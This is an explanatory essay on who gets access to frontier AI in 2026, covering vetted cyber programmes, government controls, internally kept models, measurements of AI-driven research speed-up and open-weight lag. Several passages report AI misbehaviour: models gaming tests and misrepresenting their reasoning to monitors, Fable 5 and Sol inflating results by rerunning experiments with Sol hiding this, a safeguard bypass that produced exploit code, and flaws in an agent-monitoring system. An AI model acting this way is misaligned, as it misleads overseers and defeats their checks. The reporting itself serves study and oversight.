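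The tax would be hard to collect because companies could report fewer tokens than they sold. Irwin and colleagues suggest that the cloud companies that run the models should check the count from outside. If that failed, the government would charge a rate based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model itself. They also want different rates for different families of models, partly because token counts vary by language. Flat subscriptions also make it unclear what amount to tax. If a customer pays $200 for use that would cost $2,500 at list price, a 10 percent tax could be $20 or $250, depending on whether the government taxes the subscription price or the list price.

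The tax would not narrow the gap in access by itself. If companies passed on the whole 10 percent, a $20 plan would cost $22. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt tokens that businesses buy to make other products, because taxing those could discourage investment. Sales taxes usually work this way, but the exemption would cover most of the heaviest buyers. A firm running an open-weight model on its own computers might also avoid the tax because it buys no tokens, a problem the paper lists as unsolved. To widen access, a government would have to spend the revenue on something like cheaper plans, training or public compute.

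## Models released only to approved organizations

Anyone can buy as much use of Claude Fable 5.2 as they can afford. Claude Mythos 5.2 costs the same per token, but only organizations and researchers that Anthropic has approved can use it. The two are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, but Mythos has looser safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Releasing a model only to approved users is called vetted access, and it spread to the strongest American models during 2026.

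### From Project Glasswing to the November pause

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and could often write the code to exploit them. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a plan for selected organizations to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software and in open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which these organizations would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

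OpenAI followed on 7 May with a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), OpenAI trained the model mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, which it had released two weeks earlier. In the announcement's example, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write code that exploited a publicly known flaw. With the looser settings for vetted defenders, GPT-5.5 wrote the code but would not try it on a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to do both.

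On 9 June Anthropic released the successor to Mythos Preview in two forms: Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for its Glasswing partners. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

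The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. It also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and promised the government earlier access to future models. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after it had gone offline.

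On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol. At the government's request, it limited the launch to around 20 organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The Next Web (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the government was approving customers one by one. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default". The administration then approved a broad release, and the public got Sol on 9 July, Quartz (2026) reported.

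| Model | Approved organizations | General public |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Not released |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May | GPT-5.5, with more safeguards, from April |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | Fable 5, with more safeguards, from 9 June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June | 9 July |

By December, vetted access had become a standing arrangement. On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program that security teams can apply to join, and said that Glasswing's members would move into its top tier. OpenAI has also continued its series, since Anthropic's benchmarks compare Mythos 5.2 with GPT-6 Cyber. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Fable 5.2 stayed on sale, but the public can't buy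 a stronger Anthropic model until the pause ends.

### Who was on the lists

All eleven partners Anthropic named in April were American. They were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Broadcom, Cisco and Nvidia; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 organizations it did not name.

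On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they cover power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, but the company declined to name them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists the 14 countries that the Financial Times identified: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. The newspaper also reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

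OpenAI's named partners were a similar mix of large technology companies, such as Cisco and Intel, and specialist security firms, such as SentinelOne and Snyk.

Anthropic looked for organizations whose software many others depend on. It estimated that a major attack on most of the June partners could affect more than 100 million people. This rule makes sense for security, but it almost guarantees that the partners are incumbents, because start-ups rarely have that many people relying on their code.

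Outsiders still benefit when partners repair shared software. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every Windows user is safer, including Microsoft's competitors. But partners may also gain a lead in other things they build with the model. Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. It suggested watching whether those that got it would start making products that others could not match.

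### Who decides, and whether anyone can appeal

Anthropic publishes its criteria for security work in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Higher tiers allow more dangerous work and require more evidence.

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Analysing malicious software, checking flaws | Two days |
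| Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Authorized test attacks | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Test attacks on systems such as power grids | None |

The lowest tier is fairly open. A freelance researcher on a $20 plan can apply with a government-issued photo ID and a description of their work. Red Team Access is harder for newcomers to get. An established testing firm can qualify with a recognized accreditation. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent work, so two skilled hackers who started a company last month would not qualify. The US government takes part in reviewing every application for Specialized Access.

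A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence. Anthropic describes no way to appeal outside the company, and it reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

Anthropic also competes with some of the companies it vets. Its product Claude Security runs on Mythos 5.2. Other security firms need separate approval to use the programme's models for their customers, and they cannot yet get approval for a product that lets customers prompt the model directly. Anthropic has a safety reason for this restriction, since it can't vet every customer of every partner, but the restriction also protects Claude Security.

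The American government's criteria are much less clear. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order under which companies could voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). But the government could still use export controls, as it did with Fable 5 ten days later.

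In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun dictating which companies could use new models, a decision Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The story, reposted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), included a White House official's denial that the government approves releases. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, the companies' partner lists now required government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle, though the White House described participation as voluntary. A company that depends on government contracts, or remembers what happened to Fable 5, may not feel free to refuse.

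In early August the White House agreed on a testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, but did not publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models it covered, what its thresholds were, or which "trusted partners" would get early access. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September. A firm left off a list of trusted partners cannot tell which requirement it failed to meet, so it has nothing specific to appeal.

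*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organization, criticizes this shift, arguing that decisions about who may use these models are quietly moving out of open politics. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

### Testing the case for vetting

The main argument for vetting is that the same model can help both attackers and defenders, so giving defenders access first lets them repair flaws before criminals learn to exploit them. Vetting may also make a model harder to steal or copy. Rivals can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, which is training a cheaper model on its outputs. A company can more easily spot someone collecting outputs when it knows who its users are.

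By June, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. But Anthropic acknowledged that finding flaws was no longer the hard part. People still had to check each report, tell the software's maintainers, write a fix and get users to install it. In June the company was still discussing with outside groups how to do this on a much larger scale for open-source software.

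CyberScoop reported that defenders patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with help from Claude Security, which then ran on the publicly available Opus 4.8. At that rate, repairing 10,000 flaws would take about 14 weeks. This is only a rough guide because the two sets of flaws differ, but it suggests that a head start of a few weeks is too short.

The head start over rival models was only a few weeks. According to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026), GPT-5.5 came out just over two weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing, and security tests suggested it was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws. OpenAI's safeguards blocked many dangerous requests, so attackers did not get the same help as approved defenders. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June, and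 warned that some might release them without such safeguards.

Slow repairs are a reason to give defenders a longer head start, since a short one may not be enough. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and thousands were still open in April, so giving everyone an unrestricted Mythos Preview then would probably have helped attackers more than defenders. CyberScoop cites a joint report by three security organizations, which concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term anyway.

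Preventing copying is a weaker reason to restrict Mythos. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so a rival could try to distil most of Mythos's general reasoning and programming ability from Fable. Vetting Mythos's users therefore mainly protects the skills that Fable's safeguards block.

### Leicht's forecast of staged access

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues in *Cut Off* that these restrictions are the start of a lasting pattern. He expects an end to the period, described in the previous section, when rich and poor could buy the same AI. The essay, written in spring 2026 before the Fable order, identifies three pressures that reinforce one another.

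One reason to restrict access is security. A developer worried about misuse gives a new model to defenders first, and officials see the advantages and start to treat the practice as a rule. Officials may have reasons of their own, since an intelligence agency that knows about a flaw before the public does can use it for spying. Developers also have a commercial reason, because they can't recover the cost of a model if a competitor distils it within six months.

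Another is scarce compute. Every answer uses chips, so an AI company with too few must take capacity from one customer to serve another. This leaves a small country or firm with little bargaining power. Leicht accepts that older capabilities get cheaper quickly, but he expects the newest ones to keep getting more expensive.

The third pressure is government involvement. Once officials have a formal say over access, Leicht expects them to use it for other purposes, such as winning a trade dispute. Security worries give the government its role, and scarcity makes access more valuable as a bargaining chip. Government rules also make foreign customers more expensive to serve, so companies are less eager to use scarce compute on them.

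Leicht predicts that each new model will therefore spread in stages. American security agencies will get it first, followed by trusted defenders and then firms that pass strict identity checks. Everyone else will use it through limited products such as chatbots, and will get unrestricted access only when the next model has started going through the same stages.

Whether the newest model is always restricted depends on how the delay compares with the time between models. If a company finishes a model every $G$ weeks and the public gets each one $L$ weeks late, then the newest model is unavailable to the public for this share of the time:

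$$\min\left(1, \frac{L}{G}\right)$$

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April and previewed GPT-5.6 Sol about nine weeks later. The public waited 13 days for Sol, about a fifth of that interval. The delay would have had to last nine weeks for the newest model to be restricted all the time. If companies start releasing models more often while government reviews take just as long, the share of time the newest model is restricted will rise.

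Events since the essay support parts of the forecast. The launch of Sol closely followed Leicht's stages, and Anthropic's November pause could make the public wait much longer than 13 days. Fable is also a limited product of the kind he described. But the prices of the top models have not risen as he expected. Mythos 5.2 is stronger than Mythos Preview and costs about a third as much per token, although a model can cost more overall if it needs more tokens for each task.

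Leicht proposes four remedies. Governments and companies should make the world harder to attack, for example by screening orders for biological materials, so that new models are less frightening. They should build many more data centres. Countries without their own frontier models should offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access. These countries should also keep some ability to build AI themselves in case the guarantees fail.

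The main objection to Leicht's forecast is that nobody can recall open-weight models, and if they stay only a few months behind, restricting the newest model only delays access by a few months. Leicht replies that in a contest, such as one between attackers and defenders or between rival firms, a good model isn't enough if the other side has a better one. The Fable episode partly supports the objection, since Kimi K2.7 could do everything in the report that alarmed the government. But if open-weight developers rely on distilling the strongest models, tighter control of those models could slow them down.

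### Graded access or an open frontier

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose a formal system of graded access with three tiers. Systems for learning would be open to everyone, often with published weights. Systems for research and business would require users to register, with stricter checks for stronger models. Frontier systems would go only to vetted organizations, and their developers would not publish the weights.

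An independent body would rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, the danger of the field where people use it, and its purpose and safety record. The strictest rating would decide the system's tier. A tutoring program that could act on its own for long periods would therefore not count as a learning system just because its maker called it one.

Toh and Jain's best argument is that access through a company's servers is reversible. The company can see misuse, cut off a customer or repair a safeguard. It can do none of these things once the weights are published, and users can remove the safeguards cheaply. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model for less than $200. They also propose taking decisions about tiers away from AI companies, which would deal with the conflict of interest described above.

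The proposal's criteria may be too strict, though. Its autonomy scale lists the ability to launch other agents as a feature of the highest level, which pushes a system towards the frontier tier. Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand agents, and any Anthropic subscriber can use it. Under a strict reading, most of those subscribers would lose access, while large organizations with security departments would keep it.

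Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, opposes what he calls a "permissioned frontier". In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks, but argues that concentrating control is dangerous too. He gives the example of an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen the model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing AI system. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers protested. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to Anthropic's assumption that it was entitled to make the decision.

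He also thinks that openness makes technology safer, because more people can find mistakes and correct them. His example is the early internet, whose designers kept its basic protocols open. The comparison is imperfect, because an internet protocol, unlike a frontier model, does not help anyone find flaws in a power company's software. Cybersecurity in 2026 is also a difficult case for his argument, since defenders had plenty of people and models finding mistakes but too few people correcting them. His argument is stronger for AI safety research, where outside scientists may notice problems that a company's staff miss or prefer not to publish.

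Konwinski wants a research commons, funded by public and philanthropic money, that would give scientists frontier-scale compute and access to the best models without requiring them to join an AI company. He doesn't call for companies to publish everything. The commons would add leading researchers to the group at the frontier, but it would do little for ordinary businesses or poor countries.

### Countries without a frontier developer

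The June order showed how quickly foreigners could lose access. A hospital in Spain or a bank in Japan could have been relying on Fable 5 on Wednesday and lost it on Friday. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. With such controls, a future order might cut off only foreigners, which would cause less protest in the United States.

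American organizations also got Mythos 5 back first. The government approved its return to some of them on 26 June, and four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. The 14 countries the Financial Times named are all friendly to the United States, and all but India are rich. None is in Africa or Latin America, though the list may be incomplete.

Countries left out still benefit from repairs to software that the whole world uses, such as Linux, but get no such help with their own software, such as a national tax system or a local water company's controls. If AI becomes as important as Leicht expects, he fears they will lose much more, as countries with access gain richer economies, better public services and stronger security. He warns that such gaps have led to mass migration and war in the past.

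A government in this position could try to join a vetted programme through an alliance, as European countries may be able to do through NATO or the EU's cybersecurity agency. It could make its data centres more secure, so that running models there is less risky for American companies. It could also try Leicht's exchange of energy for access, under which a company that broke its promise would be left with an expensive data centre and no electricity.

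That bargain is vulnerable because a contract with an American company does not bind the American government. In June, Anthropic wanted to keep serving its foreign customers and could not. Leicht argues that companies with billions of dollars invested abroad would lobby hard against an order to cut off foreign customers. The bargain also favours countries with spare electricity and money for subsidies, so the poorest would have little to offer. For them, the realistic safeguard is an open-weight model already running on computers they control.

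## Models that AI companies keep for their own use

Even organizations that can use Claude Mythos 5.2 don't get Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

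The models have been difficult to control in internal tests. Companies train them partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to the people monitoring them.

Withholding a model from the public does not remove these dangers. Unreleased models caused some of the industry's worst security incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

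### How far behind the public is

Some results from unreleased models are public. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Such results are evidence of a capability gap between unreleased and public models, but they don't show how many months the public has to wait.

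Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model roughly as strong as Mythos Preview, nine weeks after it announced Mythos Preview. The public's full lag behind Anthropic's staff was longer, because the staff had used Mythos Preview before the announcement. Parekh, a commentator, guesses that staff at AI companies work with models the public may not see for a year or two.

A lag of fixed length also costs the public more when progress speeds up, because it spans more doublings of capability.

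### How a lead could compound

AI companies use their models to write code, filter training data and make the calculations on their chips more efficient. If a stronger model makes this work faster, the company with the strongest model will improve its models fastest and extend its lead. Walmart's logistics software gave it a similar advantage over competitors who couldn't buy it, but Walmart didn't use that software to develop the next version.

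A simple model shows how the lead could grow. Let $c$ be a company's capability, measured in years of progress at some past pace, and suppose that a company progresses faster when its researchers have a better model:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = 1 + kc$$

Here $k$ measures how much a better model helps. If a leader and a rival each use their own best model, subtracting the rival's equation from the leader's gives the growth of the gap $g$ between them:

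$$\frac{dg}{dt} = kg, \qquad g(t) = g_0e^{kt}$$

If $k$ is 0.5 and the leader starts half a year of progress ahead, its lead grows to 1.4 years of progress after two years and 3.7 after four.

Suppose the leader sells its best model as soon as it is ready, and the rival uses it for research too. Both companies then progress at the leader's speed, and the gap stays at half a year. In this example, the lead compounds only because the leader keeps its best model to itself.

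The model leaves out chips, money and staff, any of which could limit progress. It also overstates how secure the leader's position would be. Even in the first case, the rival reaches each level of capability only about five months after the leader, so a discovery by the rival or a failed training run by the leader could put the rival ahead.

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could make progress too fast for people to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing progress, because competition discourages any company from slowing down alone.

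### METR's measurements inside Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

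According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used an index that combines scores on many benchmarks and found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. One possible explanation is that earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, which would make the later improvement look too fast.

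METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

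These results support one step of the compounding argument, that AI can speed up the work of the company that builds it. They don't show that Anthropic is pulling away from OpenAI, which may have sped up just as much. They also cover tasks with clear answers, and METR considers the link to broader abilities uncertain.

Outsiders can't check the main conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods are improving and what is holding its research back. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions also leave rivals and the public knowing less about Anthropic's lead just when it might be growing.

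Anthropic's public and private accounts differed too. In the public version of its August report, it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 but considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated that one indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

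### Epoch AI's test of inventing a method

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI could do a whole research project without human help (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on an AI chip and asked for a new way to improve a model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with a recent method, invented by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither AI had internet access or had seen the paper describing that method.

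On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower. When Epoch adjusted for running time and excluded improvements outside the rules, the figure fell to 15 percent, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol didn't mention the reruns in its write-up. A company relying on such a model for research would have to check all of the model's work.

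Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the highest score, apparently by rebuilding part of the human method from memory. Even so, neither model fully solved the task, so carrying out a known idea was difficult, as well as coming up with a new one.

Epoch's results are compatible with METR's, because human researchers can work much faster if AI writes their code and runs their experiments, even if it can't invent a good method alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life".

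Epoch studied only one invention, and outsiders can test only the models they have access to. The companies' unreleased models might do better. But as long as AI still needs expert direction, a company's lead depends partly on people who can leave. Printers who had trained in Mainz left and spread Gutenberg's secret across Europe.

### Patel's argument for releasing models first

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap between internal and public models to widen unless governments intervene. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't advance AI research. The company has to build filters against misuse, arrange secure hosting with cloud companies, and deal with lawyers and the press. It also has to train the model for tasks customers want, such as designing slides.

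The drawbacks of releasing models could grow as the models improve. A stronger model needs better safeguards, and if each release threatens the jobs of another group of workers, the company may fear a political reaction that it could avoid by keeping its models private. Meanwhile, the benefits of release fall. Patel thinks being first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would earn a leading company far more in the long run than selling somewhat more of its current models. Working on releases takes its engineers away from that goal.

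The argument probably understates how much companies need the income from sales, which helps pay for chips and persuades investors to invest more. If OpenAI held back its best model while Google sold one nearly as good, OpenAI would also lose customers. A company is therefore most tempted to hold back its best model when it has a long lead, which is also when access matters most for entrenchment.

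Patel proposes that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days. He is amending an idea from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), who called in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation with a speed limit on AI that improves itself. As quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to improve its future ones. Amodei would let the company keep the model private during the wait, whereas Patel would start the wait only when the public got the model.

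Patel wouldn't force companies to release every model. They could take time to build safeguards, and could sell a more restricted version of the model they use themselves, as Anthropic does with Fable and Mythos. He hopes the rule would give companies more experience with how their models behave, show the public what AI can do, and prevent a dangerous concentration of power in the leading company.

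### Misuse, small developers and enforcement

A rule that rewards release might push dangerous models onto the market. Patel replies that a model too dangerous for customers is even more dangerous when it is used to build the next model. He argues that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a biological weapon, they can't be trusted to catch it sabotaging its successor.

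He is right about a model that deceives its developers. But some models could be reasonably safe inside a company and dangerous outside it. A model might follow its instructions honestly and still give weapons advice to a skilled user who disguised the request. Anthropic's own researchers would have no reason to try that, but some of its millions of customers would. Filtering weapons questions is also a different task from checking for sabotage, so a company could be good at one and bad at the other.

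Anthropic has paused general release of new models until its filters improve, but it can still use them for its own research. If Patel's rule applied, Anthropic also couldn't use any model held back by the pause to build a successor. That would give it a strong reason to improve its filters, and perhaps a reason to declare them good enough too soon.

A release rule could be hard on small developers. Amazon and Google already have the lawyers, security staff and customers that a public service requires, while a start-up with fifty employees and one specialized model might have none of them. Governments could apply the rule only to models above a certain capability, which would spare most start-ups. But a start-up that reached the frontier would have to pay for a public service just as it began to threaten the leaders, so the rule could protect the companies it was meant to restrain. One remedy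 would be to let a small developer satisfy the rule by offering its model through an established cloud service.

Enforcement would be easier in one respect than under Amodei's rule, because anyone can see whether a model is on sale. An inspector would still have to check that the company was not using a stronger one in private. Companies also improve their models in small steps, so the law would have to say when a model counts as new. It would also have to define what it means to use a model to build its successor, since even a model that tidies up a programmer's code helps a little. An American law would not cover foreign developers.

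The rule might help rival developers less than it seems to, and less than it helps ordinary customers. Patel says it could be sensible for public models to refuse frontier AI research, so that foreign competitors could not use them to catch up during the wait. But American rivals could not use them for that research either. After 90 days, the leader could use its model to develop the successor while everyone else had a version that refused, and its lead could start compounding again.

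### Anthropic's two-week wait

Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment and calls it far too weak. If the company needs six more generations of models to reach a critical level of capability, as he supposes it might, the waits would add up to at most 84 days.

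Forecasters have estimated the delay using the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress. Lifland, who works there, estimated that a 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by about two months. Using the same model, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that superintelligence would arrive 37 days later with a 14-day wait and 126 days later with a 60-day one.

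The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. All these figures depend on one group's assumptions about how quickly AI will take over research, so their agreement is weak evidence. The figures also measure how much the frontier slows down, not how the lead is shared. A two-week delay does not help the public catch up if the company then uses the model privately for six months.

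Anthropic has also delayed the main training run for its next model from November to January, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). The delay slows the company's progress and gives others a little time to catch up. But its research continues, and Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

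Outsiders would also need to see Anthropic's internal records to know whether it was keeping its promise to wait. The promise allows the company to use a new model for safety research or office work from the first day, and the company decides which models advance the frontier.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. They can publish their conclusions without the company's approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI safety. Each works within an agreed scope. OpenAI can remove confidential information from their reports and ask them to delay publication.

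For its assessment, METR saw Anthropic's private risk report and performance data on unreleased models, which no customer could have seen. But Lorica notes that it did not have unrestricted access to the models or to Anthropic's internal systems. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities, which would have helped to show how much of the company's capacity went into extending its lead.

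Evaluators with access to OpenAI's internal systems have found problems that outsiders could not. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities in it. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified that. Because OpenAI's new agreements are narrower in scope, an evaluator may understand one safeguard well without seeing how the company uses its best model elsewhere.

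Evaluators who rely on a company's permission have reasons to be careful about criticizing it. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Evaluators can tell the public that a company is using a dangerous model, but they can't make the company stop. Amodei wants legislation that would require every frontier company to admit evaluators and would let the government block internal use as well as public release. Lifland supports both measures, but expects officials and companies to disagree often about which models are safe enough, because the science of assessing their risks is still poor.

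## Openly released models and falling prices

Anthropic can decide who uses Claude Mythos 5.2 because it controls the model's weights. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it is released, so the tiers described so far matter less the more closely open-weight models follow closed ones.

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models, but American ones released several in the second half of 2026. These were among the leaders late in the year, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*:

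| Model | Developer | Country | Notable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | Highest overall score on 3 December |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | China | Best open model on hacking tests in October |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | China | Top of a widely used ranking of open models in October |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | China | Strong programming at a low price |
| Ergo | Amazon | US | Highest American score on 3 December |
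| Beam 1.0 | Reflection | US | A licence with few restrictions |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Nvidia | US | Runs on a powerful laptop |

### How far behind the open models are

To measure the lag, researchers score models on the same tests and work out how long ago a closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index that Raschka used, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

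Epoch AI averaged the lag over a longer period, from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and found the most recent date when the closed frontier was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is lenient because it counts an open model as level if it scores higher in just 5 percent of recalculations from random samples of the results. When Epoch AI required the open model to score higher outright, the average lag was six months.

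Open models appear further behind on tests whose questions are private. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model performed about as well as two-month-old American models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, added other tests, including two with private questions, and found that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models do this more aggressively than developers of closed ones.

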